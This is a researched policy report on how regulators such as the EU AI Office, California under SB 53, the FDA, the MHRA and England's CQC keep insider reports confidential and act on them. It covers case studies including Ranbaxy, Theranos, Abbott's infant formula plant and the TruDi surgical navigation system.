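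Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, this protects trade secrets, source code, investigations, national security and court proceedings. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*. The AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until a year later.

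The fourth paragraph of Article 78 preserves the authorities' rights and obligations to issue warnings. The AI Office could probably tell hospitals that a model gives dangerous advice about drug doses without publishing the model's code or training methods. The article sets no notice period like the CPSC's 15 days, and no date on which the secrecy ends.

Gauci, a lawyer, argued in *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025) that companies could use Article 78 to obstruct the regulator itself. He objected that the article does not distinguish between publishing information and showing it confidentially to officials, and that companies can claim trade secrecy with little evidence. He proposed giving companies 30 days to justify each claim, after which the regulator would automatically get access to the information in a secure setting.

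The objection rightly warns about delay but seems to overstate what the article allows. Gauci says disclosure is permitted only where "strictly necessary", but the article applies those words to the data that authorities request. The article gives companies no right to refuse a valid request because the answer contains a trade secret. Gauci also pointed to a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about credit scoring, that a company can't decide for itself whether its information is a protected secret.

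For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) now lets the Commission set a deadline for companies to justify their confidentiality claims document by document and supply redacted versions. If a company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission may also disclose a genuine secret if there is an "overriding interest" in doing so, but it must first give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and then wait at least another week before disclosing it. The FDA's commissioner has no comparable power over trade secrets.

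Under the same regulation, people who voluntarily supply documents, including insiders, "agree" that the accused company may get access to them after the Commission has issued its preliminary findings. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts normally see the whole file without redactions, but they are not allowed to pass it on to the company. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if the harm to the person who supplied it would outweigh the company's need for it.

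CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, thought the draft gave outsiders too much access. Its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) objected specifically to access without redactions, which the final version still allows. Such access could also expose insiders. The Whistleblower Directive should keep their names secret, but a lawyer reading an unredacted memo might recognise whose copy it was. It is unclear how the Commission will reconcile the access rules with the Directive, so insiders should ask through the secure inbox before they send a document that could identify them.

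### The UK's medicines and devices regulator

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is subject to the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which has exemptions for personal data, information supplied in confidence, investigations and commercial interests. For investigations and commercial interests, the MHRA can withhold information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release. In the US, the FDA does not apply this test to requests for business secrets.

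The MHRA can refuse to release an insider's report while it investigates, because publicity might harm the case. The Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 allows the government to disclose information about a device to warn the public of a safety concern, so the MHRA does not have to wait for a request. The MHRA can also be more candid in private than in public, as it was in a letter to a doctor about the digital health company Babylon.

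### California's yearly summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts reports about AI that covered employees make under the law from disclosure under the state's Public Records Act. It also exempts companies' reports of critical safety incidents and their assessments of risk from internal use. The exemption has no end date, whereas the FDA's investigation records become available to the public once the case closes.

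The legislators justified the exemption by finding that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety, or compromise the response to an incident, if it became public. This reason is unrelated to trade secrets. It makes sense for a report that explains how to get a model to help with a pathogen, but the exemption also covers reports for which it makes less sense, such as one about a company that missed a filing deadline.

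The exemption applies only to reports from covered employees. If a software engineer with no safety duties reports a violation under California's general whistleblower law, the state would need another exemption, such as the one for investigations, to keep the report secret.

California's Attorney General and its Office of Emergency Services may pass employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security when they do so.

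From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise a company's trade secrets or cybersecurity, an employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described a summary that the Attorney General would "publish". The final law only requires the office to send the report to the Legislature and the Governor, though it will probably become public, since reports to the Legislature usually do.

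A summary can't be very informative if it covers only a few companies. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. Suppose there are still two, A and B, and according to the summary, the Attorney General reviewed three reports, including one about the theft of model weights. Company B's managers know that nobody stole its weights, so they can guess that the report was about A. Company A's managers learn something worse for the reporter, that one of the handful of employees who knew about the theft has told the state.

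The Attorney General could avoid this by merging categories, combining several years or replacing small numbers with "fewer than five". But if there were only three reports, "fewer than five" might be the whole summary. Readers would know that someone had reported something, and could see over the years whether the number was growing, but not which model was involved or whether it was still dangerous. The law also doesn't require the Attorney General to reveal how many reports were substantiated or what the office did about them.

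A summary with no reports would also be hard to interpret. The companies might have had no serious problems, or their employees might not have trusted the state enough to report them.

### A faulty medical AI tool, from report to recall

In this invented case, a company sells AI software that flags brain bleeds on head scans. On 1 February 2027, one of its engineers reports anonymously to the FDA that the latest update misses small bleeds in scans from one brand of scanner, and that managers released it despite a failed test.

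After receiving the report, the FDA could repeat what is already public, such as when it authorised the software and what injury reports its database contains. It would normally decline to confirm that it had received an insider's report or was investigating. Some regulators are more forthcoming. One in California, for example, commented publicly on an anonymous letter about the robotaxi company Cruise. The FDA's governing statute lets the agency immediately publicise a danger it considers imminent, but officials would hesitate to do that on the word of someone they can't identify.

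From 1 to 5 March, FDA inspectors visit the company. Their notes are confidential, partly because they contain information about an open investigation, as the FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual 2025* (2025) explains. On the last day, the inspectors give the company a Form 483, which lists the problems they found.

Under the eCFR's *Administrative enforcement records*, once the FDA has shown a company an enforcement record, such as an inspection form, it must also make that record available to everyone else. A hospital could then request the form and would eventually receive a copy without the trade secrets, but it would first have to know that there had been an inspection. The FDA posts some of these forms online, either on its own initiative or because many people have asked for them, according to the trade article *FDA 483s and Responses available in the World Wide Web*. The inspectors'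 full report remains secret unless the agency chooses to release it.

The company has 15 working days, until 26 March, to reply if it wants to be sure the FDA will consider its answer before deciding whether to send a warning letter. The reply doesn't satisfy the FDA, which sends the letter on 3 May and can publish it immediately. In the letter, the FDA could say that the update misses small bleeds and that the company released it without adequate testing. The FDA would black out details of how the algorithm works. It would attribute the findings to the inspection and have no reason to mention the engineer.

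When the company recalls the update on 1 July, the FDA can name the product and the affected versions, explain the fault and tell hospitals what to do. The FDA lists recalls in a weekly report but may delay announcing one if publicity could cause patients needless anxiety before they have spoken to their doctors.

The inspectors' report becomes available when the case closes, which could take years if the FDA took the company to court. A hospital could then learn that the test had failed before the release, as the engineer had originally reported.

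The engineer might learn little before the public does. FDA rules treat a record that the agency has given to any member of the public as open to all, so officials can't privately show her a document from the investigation. They could still tell her that they received her report if she left a way to reach her.

### The device database and the TruDi reports

The FDA keeps an insider's report secret, but it publishes thousands of unconfirmed reports about named devices in MAUDE, its database of malfunctions and injuries. These reports come from manufacturers, hospitals, patients and others. One alleges that the algorithm in Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, mislabels parts of the fetus. The FDA's rules forbid the agency and the manufacturer to identify anyone who reports voluntarily, but they allow the product to be named.

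In February 2026, Reuters examined reports about the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the system now used AI. By then, the FDA had received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, it received at least 100 more, also unconfirmed. They describe injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

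Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull. Two other patients had strokes after damage to a major artery and sued in Texas, alleging that the AI had contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters there was no credible evidence of a causal link, and that the reports showed only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

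Reports rose about ninefold, from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in roughly four years). But the database doesn't record how many operations used the system. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would not have changed. Surgeons may also have become more willing to report problems once they knew the product contained AI, and one injury can produce several reports.

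Even an accurate report of an injury may not identify the cause. A surgeon might have misread a correct display, or a sensor with no AI in it might have slipped. To find out whether the AI caused the injury, investigators would need to compare the displayed position with the instrument's actual position, then run the older software on the same data. If the older version made the same error, the AI would be an unlikely cause.

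An insider could supply some of this evidence, such as a test comparing the two versions, and could also say what the company knew. One of the Texas lawsuits alleges that Acclarent's president at the time wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool". The allegation is unproven and became public through a court filing, not through the FDA's database. Courts can also keep information from the public. In one of the cases, a protective order kept Reuters from seeing the surgeon's records.

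Recalls are better evidence of a fault, because somebody has decided the product needs correcting. Reuters cites research from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. These figures don't show that AI caused each fault.

### Whether silence protects the public

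Regulators can most easily justify withholding a report from the public before anyone has checked it. In the earlier example, only 10 of 29 detailed anonymous reports were true, so a regulator that published them all would have wrongly accused the makers of 19 sound products. A correction months later might not bring back their customers.

An early warning can also harm patients. Suppose the brain-scan software's defect, if it is real, makes doctors across the country overlook one bleed a day. Suppose also that the software helps them find two bleeds every five days, or 0.4 a day, that they would otherwise miss. If a warning led every hospital to switch it off, patients would be better off only if the chance of a defect was above 40%:

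chance of a defect × 1 bleed overlooked per day > 0.4 bleeds found per day

In the earlier example, a detailed anonymous report raised the chance to 34%, which is too low to justify the warning. A test log that confirmed the report raised it to 81%, which is more than enough. A narrower warning, asking hospitals to double-check scans from one brand of scanner, would burden patients much less and could be worth issuing at 34%.

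Inspectors had the log by 5 March, but the recall came 118 days later. If the defect was real, the software made doctors overlook 118 bleeds in that time and helped them find about 47, a net increase of about 71 missed bleeds. Little in the FDA's rules required the agency to wait. It could have released the inspection form and described the danger without publishing the algorithm, so most of the delay would have been its own choice.

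The need for secrecy to protect evidence also weakens as an investigation proceeds. A company that hears about a report too early could delete messages or agree on a story with its staff. Once the inspectors have copied the test log, the company can no longer destroy the only copy, although publicity could still influence witnesses.

Officials also argue that companies are more candid if they trust the regulator to keep their secrets. The European Commission's *Recital 167* presents confidentiality as a basis for "trustful and constructive cooperation". The recital refers to cooperation between authorities, but the same reasoning could apply to companies. Candour matters less where a regulator can demand documents and fine companies for misleading answers, as the AI Office can, but it still matters for problems the regulator doesn't know to ask about, which are also the ones insiders are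 most likely to reveal.

Regulators have a further reason to stay silent about general-purpose models, which rarely applies to medical devices: a warning might help people misuse the product. Hospitals that learn about a fault in a scan reader can avoid using it, but announcing that a particular model gives excellent advice on making a weapon might attract people who want to make one. The regulator could instead order the company to restrict the model before announcing the danger. Under its rules, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the EU market in urgent cases, even before it opens formal proceedings.

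Withholding information from the person who made the report is harder to justify than withholding it from the public. An insider who hears nothing for six months can't tell whether the regulator is investigating carefully or has ignored the report, and may go to a journalist. All 16 of AIWI's cases reached the public that way, although nobody knows how many of those insiders had first tried a regulator. A journalist who publishes their documents may expose trade secrets and alert the company before investigators arrive, so the regulator's silence can lead to the disclosures it was meant to prevent. A short message confirming that someone is working on the report would reveal little to anyone else.

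### When an insider in the EU may go public

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects some insiders who make their information public. Article 15 sets out several ways to qualify.

An insider can first report to an authority, either directly or after reporting to the company, and go public if no appropriate action follows by the authority's deadline for feedback. Someone who reported to the AI Office on 1 February 2027 would normally have to wait until early May.

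The directive does not require "appropriate action" to be visible. If the AI Office demanded documents in March and said nothing publicly, it might have acted appropriately even though the model was still on sale in May. The insider therefore needs the feedback the office owes her to judge whether she is free to speak. If the office replied only that it was "assessing the matter", she might have to guess whether a court would find that it had acted appropriately.

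An insider does not have to wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. A model about to leak working instructions for a weapon would probably qualify, but a missed deadline for publishing a summary of training data would not.

A whistleblower can also go public without reporting first if she reasonably believes that an external report would expose her to retaliation or, in the particular circumstances, would be unlikely to succeed. The directive gives two examples of such circumstances: someone may conceal or destroy evidence, or the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer or involved in the breach. General distrust of regulators is unlikely to be enough.

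If she meets one of these conditions, the directive's protection for necessary disclosures of trade secrets also covers what she publishes. She would be safer publishing a test result than a whole folder of source code. Some member states have separate rules protecting people who go directly to the press, and Article 15 leaves those rules in place.

SB 53 has no equivalent, so a Californian engineer who gets tired of hearing nothing from the state and goes to a newspaper would have to rely on another law for protection.

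## Insider reports about drug, blood-test and infant formula makers

Regulators of medicines, laboratories and food have handled insiders' reports for so long that outsiders can now trace some from the first message to the final penalty. Three well-known American cases involve the drug maker Ranbaxy, the blood-testing company Theranos and an infant formula plant owned by Abbott. Insiders at Ranbaxy and Theranos wrote to regulators under false names. The regulator knew the name of the Abbott insider but still lost the report.

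### Fabricated data at Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, an Indian company, sold generic drugs (cheaper copies of brand-name medicines) in more than 150 countries. In August 2004 its head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked Dinesh Thakur, who managed research information, to compare the company's test data with what it had told regulators. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) describes what Thakur's team found. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight of 163 products approved and sold in Brazil since 2000. For its HIV drugs, it had taken ingredients that failed purity tests and mixed them with good ones until the blend passed. Company scientists told the team that in some tests meant to show that a copy worked like the original drug, Ranbaxy had tested the original instead of the copy.

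Late in 2004 Kumar told a committee of the board that Ranbaxy had fabricated data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. The directors did not back his plan to withdraw the drugs and tell regulators, and he resigned within two days. Thakur left in April 2005, after the company accused him of viewing pornography at work. He says its IT department planted the evidence. He told Kalbag and Sharma, in *FDA has learnt from the Ranbaxy Case*, that the company did not let him take the notes of his interviews with staff, which could have helped prove the fraud.

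### What Thakur's emails made possible

On 15 August 2005 Thakur opened a Yahoo account and wrote to regulators in the United States, Britain and Brazil, and to the World Health Organization (WHO). According to Eban, he used broken English and posed as a company scientist whom Ranbaxy was forcing to falsify data. Sood writes in *Ex Ranbaxy Promoters Arrested* that the account was in the name of Malvinder Singh, a member of Ranbaxy's founding family who soon became its chief executive, and that the FDA came to know the sender as "Mr M". Using Singh's name probably made the scientist's story less convincing.

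Eban writes that nobody replied, and that the message was not authoritative or detailed enough. But in *The Dark Side of Indian Pharma*, an interview on the podcast The Seen and the Unseen, Thakur recalls that the WHO thanked him politely and Britain did not reply. He then wrote directly to the FDA's commissioner, alleging that Ranbaxy sold "untested, spurious, ineffective medication". Edwin Rivera-Martinez, who ran investigations in the FDA's drug centre, wrote back and asked for a conference call. Thakur had hoped to give regulators a lead and stay out of the investigation, but he agreed.

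From then on, the Yahoo account served much the same purpose as a secure inbox, though it wasn't secure. Thakur sent his information bit by bit because he thought no one would believe the whole story at once about such a large company. In October 2005, Rivera-Martinez's division asked for urgent inspections. It also advised inspectors to collect documents on the day they requested them, because the informant had said the company forged records overnight.

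The FDA still gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice, as was standard for overseas inspections. In January 2006 Thakur relayed a warning from former colleagues that senior managers were staying at the plants and producing documents for the inspectors to find.

Inspectors arrived at the Paonta Sahib plant on 20 February 2006, 189 days after Thakur's first emails. They found that staff routinely discarded raw data and did not investigate patients' complaints. The chambers for testing how long drugs last contained stray samples, and there were no logbooks to identify them. FDA inspectors had passed the same plant in December 2004. The 2006 inspectors may have had more to find, because in 2005 Ranbaxy decided to move production of its drugs for the US market to Paonta Sahib. But inspectors could hardly have guessed that the company forged documents overnight.

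The FDA had probably learned Thakur's name by 11 October 2006, though exactly when is unclear. He first met its agents in person that day, according to SuperSummary, a study guide to Eban's later book. He also gave the agency a detailed plan of Ranbaxy's American headquarters before agents searched it in February 2007.

Thakur had been helping the FDA without a lawyer for about 18 months when its staff told him that they could no longer protect him and that he should find one. In 2007 he sued Ranbaxy on the government's behalf, under a law that gives such plaintiffs a share of any money recovered. The complaint stayed secret, but the government knew who had filed it, so his reporting was now confidential rather than anonymous.

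The public did not learn Thakur's name until May 2013. Six months later, for security reasons, he was still reluctant to say where he was (Dey, 2013, *Meet the man who exposed Ranbaxy's fraud*).

### Eight years to a guilty plea

Thakur expected the FDA to act within days. Instead, ten days after the conference call, it announced that it had approved a Ranbaxy AIDS drug for children. Rivera-Martinez explained that the approval came before Thakur contacted the agency and that only proof of fraud could reverse it. Nine months after Thakur first wrote, Ranbaxy had six new approvals.

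About four months after the inspection, the FDA told Ranbaxy that it would not consider new applications for drugs made at Paonta Sahib until the company fixed the problems. This did not affect drugs already on sale or applications from other plants. In September 2008 the agency blocked imports of 30 Ranbaxy drugs, 11 of which it had approved after first hearing from Thakur. It did not recall those drugs from American pharmacies.

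The public learned little in the meantime. After the 2007 search, Ranbaxy said it knew of no wrongdoing. David Nelson, an investigator for the congressional committee that oversees the FDA, says an FDA official assured him the warrant had nothing to do with drug quality. The Justice Department gave the first rough outline of the fraud in a court filing in mid-2008.

Thakur's own complaint became public only when the case ended. Extracts in Pink Sheet (2013) show that it was more specific than his first emails. He alleged, for example, that Ranbaxy had made up individual results in its studies of how long drugs last and had deliberately misstated the size of the batches it tested.

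On 13 May 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven criminal counts and agreed to pay $500 million. Thakur's share was $48.6 million, according to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists. Prosecutors charged no current or former executives.

The FDA maintains that it acted appropriately on the evidence it had. One of its agents told Thakur that proving even half of his claims would bring down the company, and that it would be terrible to lose on a technicality. That risk was a good reason to prepare a prosecution slowly, but not to keep approving the company's drugs. In February 2009 the agency placed Paonta Sahib under a policy that required Ranbaxy to prove its data were honest, so the FDA no longer had to prove they weren't. Eban's account doesn't explain why the agency couldn't have done this soon after the 2006 inspection.

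Nobody knows how many patients the delay harmed. Thakur told Kalbag and Sharma that no one could conclusively say the drugs had done direct harm, partly because countries such as India and South Africa had weaker systems for collecting reports from patients.

Companies abroad may still get time to prepare for inspectors. Thakur told a Senate hearing, *Poisoned Pills*, in June 2026 that in 2015 the FDA had suspended a programme of unannounced and short-notice foreign inspections, and that a replacement had been slow to arrive (*Testimony of Dinesh S Thakur* (2026)).

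### Two reports about Theranos

Theranos claimed that its device, the Edison, could run medical tests on a few drops of blood. Tyler Shultz, who joined the company in 2013, found that results varied widely when staff retested the same blood. According to KQED, he said the company routinely omitted outliers from the reports meant to show that its tests worked. He also discovered that Theranos ran its quality-control checks on ordinary commercial machines instead of the Edison, according to Michigan Public (2022), so the checks provided no information about the device.

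Shultz complained to the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, who referred him to a vice-president. He also appealed unsuccessfully to his grandfather George Shultz, a former US Secretary of State who sat on the company's board. He reported his concerns to New York State's public-health laboratory under an alias, according to BioSpace's *The 27-Year Old Who Blew Up Theranos*.

In 2014 he emailed Holmes about failed quality checks and quit the next day. The company's president, Sunny Balwani, replied by belittling his understanding of mathematics and laboratory science (Dark Daily, 2022).

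New York does not appear to have taken any public action against Theranos over the complaint. The company later accused Shultz of leaking trade secrets and threatened to sue him. An alias was unlikely to protect him for long, because he had already raised similar objections with Holmes under his own name.

Erika Cheung, who had also worked in the laboratory, wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the main federal regulator of clinical laboratories, in September 2015, apparently under her own name. CMS surveyed the Theranos laboratory that November. In January 2016 the government told the company that its practices "pose immediate jeopardy to patient safety", according to *Theranos Practices ‘Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patient Safety,’ Government Says* (Nusca, 2016). Six years later a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

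Cheung's name may have made her easier to believe and to question, but it is unlikely to be the main reason her report was followed by action and Shultz's wasn't. Thakur, like Shultz, used a false name, and the FDA still inspected Ranbaxy. A lack of detail isn't a convincing explanation either, because Shultz described a specific practice that an inspector could check by comparing the quality-control records with the machines used for patients.

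Which regulator received the report probably mattered more. The laboratory was in California, where CMS could inspect it and threaten its licence to operate, while New York mostly had authority over tests on its own residents.

Timing is another possible explanation. The *Wall Street Journal* published its first exposé of Theranos, with Shultz and Cheung both as sources, in October 2015, between Cheung's letter and the November survey. CMS therefore had both an insider's letter and a national scandal to consider, and it is impossible to say how much each contributed. New York had received its complaint earlier, when most people still admired the company.

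### The complaint about Abbott's infant formula plant

In February 2021 a former employee of Abbott's plant in Sturgis, Michigan, complained that it was breaking rules that the FDA enforces. Abbott had about 40% of the American infant formula market and made about 40% of its formula at Sturgis, so the plant supplied roughly 16% of the country's formula. Agri-Pulse puts the plant's share of the country's formula at 40%, apparently confusing the two figures.

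The complaint was confidential but not anonymous. The employee's lawyer sent it to the Department of Labor, which must, under its rules, give the FDA an unredacted copy. FDA staff later arranged to interview the employee. Anonymity therefore did not cause the delays that followed.

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, reconstructed the events in an audit, *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024).

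| Date | What happened | Days since the complaint reached the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2021 | The lawyer sends the complaint to the Department of Labor | – |
| 19 February 2021 | The department emails it to the FDA's inbox for whistleblowers | 0 |
| 20 September 2021 | The FDA begins a routine inspection of the plant | 213 |
| 21 October 2021 | FDA district staff acknowledge a new complaint from the same person | 244 |
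| 30 December 2021 | The FDA tells Abbott it wants to inspect, then postpones because of a COVID-19 outbreak at the plant | 314 |
| 31 January 2022 | The inspection begins | 346 |
| 14 February 2022 | The October complaint reaches the FDA's acting commissioner | 360 |
| 17 February 2022 | The FDA warns the public and Abbott recalls formula | 363 |
| 7 June 2022 | The FDA finds the February 2021 complaint | 473 |

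The largest delay came from a single emailed complaint, which someone at the FDA archived by mistake. That person was covering, alongside other duties, for the national consumer complaint coordinator, who was supposed to watch the inbox. The coordinator post was vacant from January 2020 to the end of July 2021. Nobody noticed the mistake until a press inquiry prompted a search, almost four months after the recall.

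The inspectors who visited the plant in September 2021 therefore didn't know what the employee had alleged. On the day they arrived, the FDA received a report that an infant fed Sturgis formula had a *Cronobacter* infection, which is rare but can kill young babies. The staff who handled that report didn't know an inspection was under way, and the inspectors learned of the report only after they had finished.

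In October the lawyer tried again, sending paper copies by courier to seven FDA officials and emailing several. District staff received the email but had no procedure requiring them to alert senior leaders. The paper copies did not reach those leaders, probably because the pandemic had left the mailroom short of staff.

The inspection began 102 days after that. The FDA spent 70 of those days deciding to inspect and preparing, and the outbreak delayed it for the other 32. The employee's scheduling conflicts held up the interview for about two weeks in December, but the inspector general found that the FDA could have inspected without waiting for the interview. The FDA's commissioner told Congress in May 2022 that the agency had been "too slow" in both the interview and the inspection.

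The recall came only 17 days after inspectors entered the plant. Samples they took from parts of the plant that did not touch the formula tested positive for *Cronobacter*. If someone had read the first email properly, the September visit might have produced the same evidence. An earlier special inspection would have been harder to arrange, because the FDA had suspended routine inspections until July 2021.

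It is also uncertain whether the delay led to any deaths. Before the recall was complete, the FDA had received reports of four infants who were hospitalized after consuming Sturgis formula. Two of them died. A draft of the audit said faster action might have prevented these illnesses. The inspector general removed the sentence after the FDA objected that genetic tests had not matched the patients' bacteria to the plant's. However, the FDA itself had concluded in a March 2022 assessment that four such cases in six months pointed to a common source at Sturgis.

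Parents learned in February 2022 that the formula might be dangerous, but the full account of the lost complaint did not come out until the audit in June 2024, according to *The FDA lost a whistleblower complaint about unsanitary conditions* (Shastri, 2024).

### How the FDA handles insiders' reports now

The FDA had no written procedure for insiders' reports until July 2021, when it added to its manual the staff's existing practice of treating them like customer complaints. An allegation from a former factory worker was therefore handled the same way as a complaint about a bad smell. The FDA generally follows up open complaints at the next scheduled inspection.

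How staff classify a complaint can greatly affect how soon the FDA follows up. The inspector general examined 58 consumer complaints about Sturgis formula. Follow-up took nine days on average for the 18 that staff had marked for immediate action, and 188 days for the 40 they had left for the next inspection. FDA policy called for immediate follow-up of all complaints about infant formula, but most of the 58 arrived after the recall, when follow-up may have been less urgent.

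On 9 June 2022, two days after finding the lost email, the FDA assigned specific officials to monitor the inbox and send each report to the right district office. These officials must also talk regularly with the Department of Labor about open cases. The agency later added rules for alerting senior leaders.

In 2024 the inspector general made nine recommendations, all of which the FDA accepted. By April 2026 eight were closed, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. The FDA has:

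- trained additional staff to cover the coordinator's job, including the inbox
- introduced regular reports to senior leaders on open whistleblower complaints
- arranged for inspectors to hear about new complaints while they are still at a plant
- adopted procedures for deciding when an inspection is urgent enough to go ahead during a public health emergency

The recommendation that is still open concerns how the FDA would order an infant formula recall if a company refused to start one. An update was due in October 2026.

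These changes closely address the failures at Sturgis. But a closed recommendation shows only that the FDA has adopted a procedure. The inspector general did not test the 2022 procedures, so its review does not show whether a report sent today would reach the right person. An inexpensive test would be to send the inbox a few realistic dummy complaints, some during holidays, and time how long each takes to reach an investigator.

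Better handling of complaints also can't replace reports from insiders. During the period the audit covered, Abbott's own tests found *Cronobacter* in finished formula three times. The company did not have to tell the FDA, because it had not distributed those batches. In two of the cases, the agency learned of the result more than a year later, when inspectors found the records, though an employee could have reported it the same day.

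### Detail, follow-up and routing

The table compares how long each report waited for an inspection.

| Report | Name the regulator had | Wait for an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Thakur to the FDA, August 2005 | False | 189 days |
| Shultz to New York, 2014 | False | None known |
| Cheung to CMS, September 2015 | Real, apparently | About two months at most |
| Abbott employee to the FDA, February 2021 | Real | 346 days |
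| Abbott employee to the FDA, October 2021 | Real | 102 days |

The Abbott employee's first report waited nearly twice as long as Thakur's, although the FDA had the employee's name, a lawyer's address and a plant a short flight away. Thakur had written from a Yahoo account about a factory in India. Five reports in three industries are too few to show whether regulators generally favour named senders, but they do show that giving a real name doesn't prevent delays when an agency handles incoming reports badly.

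Thakur's experience only partly supports the usual advice to be specific. Eban blames the failure of Thakur's first emails on their lack of detail and authority, but he finally got an answer by pleading with the commissioner, so the recipient may have mattered as much as the content. Much of the useful detail came later, as he and the FDA exchanged messages. If the agency had discarded every vague report on first reading, it might never have heard about the overnight forgeries.

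Routing is probably the easiest problem to fix. The FDA lost eight months because one person covering a vacant job archived the Abbott email by mistake and nobody else was checking. The EU's AI Office could have the same problem if one of its three recipients resigned while another was on leave. An automatic alert for any report left unopened for a week would cost almost nothing, but it would have missed the Abbott email if the person who archived it had opened it first. To catch such cases, the system would have to list each report as pending until someone recorded a decision about it.

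Like the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, these cases are famous and not a representative sample. They probably make insiders look more reliable and regulators look slower than they usually are, because the news rarely covers a regulator that reads a report, visits the factory and gets the problem fixed within a month.

The known cases also leave out some failures. FDA staff looked for the Abbott complaint only because of a press inquiry, after the plant was already in the news. A similar complaint about a factory that never made the news could still be sitting in an archive.

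## Insider reports about hospitals, care homes and medical AI

England's Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals, care homes and GP practices, receives about 59 reports from staff every day. It has handled such reports for a long time, with one failure that became a national scandal. Medical AI adds a difficulty because the people who see a tool fail on the ward often work for a different organisation from the people who know how it performed in testing.

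### How the CQC sorts reports from staff

Health and care workers can contact the CQC without giving their names. The CQC's legally required annual report, *Prescribed persons report 2024/25* (2025), counts 21,432 cases from workers in the year to March 2025, which appear to be the latest figures available. It doesn't separate anonymous reports from named ones, so nobody outside the CQC can compare their outcomes. In its *Whistleblowing disclosures report 2024-25*, Scotland's Care Inspectorate says only that it can't always verify the details of anonymous complaints.

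The CQC treated 16,192 of its cases as "qualifying disclosures", the kind that British employment law protects. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, or an attempt to conceal any of these. A danger to one patient is enough, even if the employer has broken no law, so the threshold is far lower than the catastrophic-risk threshold in SB 53.

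CQC staff then sort the disclosures mainly by "safeguarding", the British term for protecting people from abuse and neglect.

| Group | What the report indicates | Disclosures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority 1 | Significant abuse or neglect that may continue, and no other authority knows | 4,541 | 28% |
| Priority 2 | Significant abuse or neglect that has ended, or that the local council already knows about | 5,060 | 31% |
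| No safeguarding information | Another concern about the service | 6,251 | 39% |
| No further action | Too little information, or no regulatory issue | 340 | 2% |

If a care assistant reports that a colleague who is still on shift is hitting residents, and nobody else knows, the CQC first refers the case to the local council, which is responsible for protecting the residents. If the colleague has left, the report drops to priority 2. A radiographer's report that her hospital's scan-reading software misses bleeds would probably fall into the third group, because a software fault is neither abuse nor neglect, although it could endanger more people than one violent carer.

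According to these figures, the CQC took action on 98% of qualifying disclosures. This rate can't be compared with the NRC's 18% substantiation rate for concerns about reactors, because the two measure different things. The CQC has no power to investigate a worker's concern directly. It uses the information to judge how risky a service is, then brings forward a planned assessment, asks the provider for specific information, or keeps the report for a current or future assessment. All three count as action, so a report kept on file until the next assessment counts the same as one that leads to a care home inspection the next day. The CQC doesn't publish how often it chose each option.

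### The warnings about Winterbourne View

Winterbourne View was a private hospital near Bristol for people with learning disabilities. In October 2010 Terry Bryan, a senior nurse there, wrote to his managers that staff were mistreating patients. He also contacted the CQC more than once under his own name, but it did not follow up his warnings.

Bryan then went to the BBC. An undercover reporter for its programme Panorama took a job at the hospital and filmed staff slapping, taunting and pinning down patients. The BBC broadcast the footage on 31 May 2011, more than seven months after Bryan's letter. The hospital closed within weeks, and a court later sentenced 11 workers, six of them to prison. The CQC apologised for not acting sooner.

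Like the Abbott employee, Bryan had given his name, so the regulator could have called him. His account was also easy to check, since an inspector could have spoken to patients and their families or visited unannounced. The local council also knew about his complaint, and CQC staff apparently assumed the council was handling it.

The CQC's current system could still allow a similar mistake. If the council already knows about continuing abuse, the CQC puts a new report in priority 2, and its published procedure for that group does not include another referral. This avoids sending the council the same case twice, but it works only if someone confirms that the council is acting, which would take one telephone call.

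### The CQC's review of how it listens

In 2022 an employment tribunal ruled in favour of Shyam Kumar, a surgeon who had advised the Care Quality Commission (CQC) on inspections. It found that the CQC, which itself receives whistleblowers' reports, had stopped using him because he raised concerns about safety. The CQC ordered a review of how it handled such concerns.

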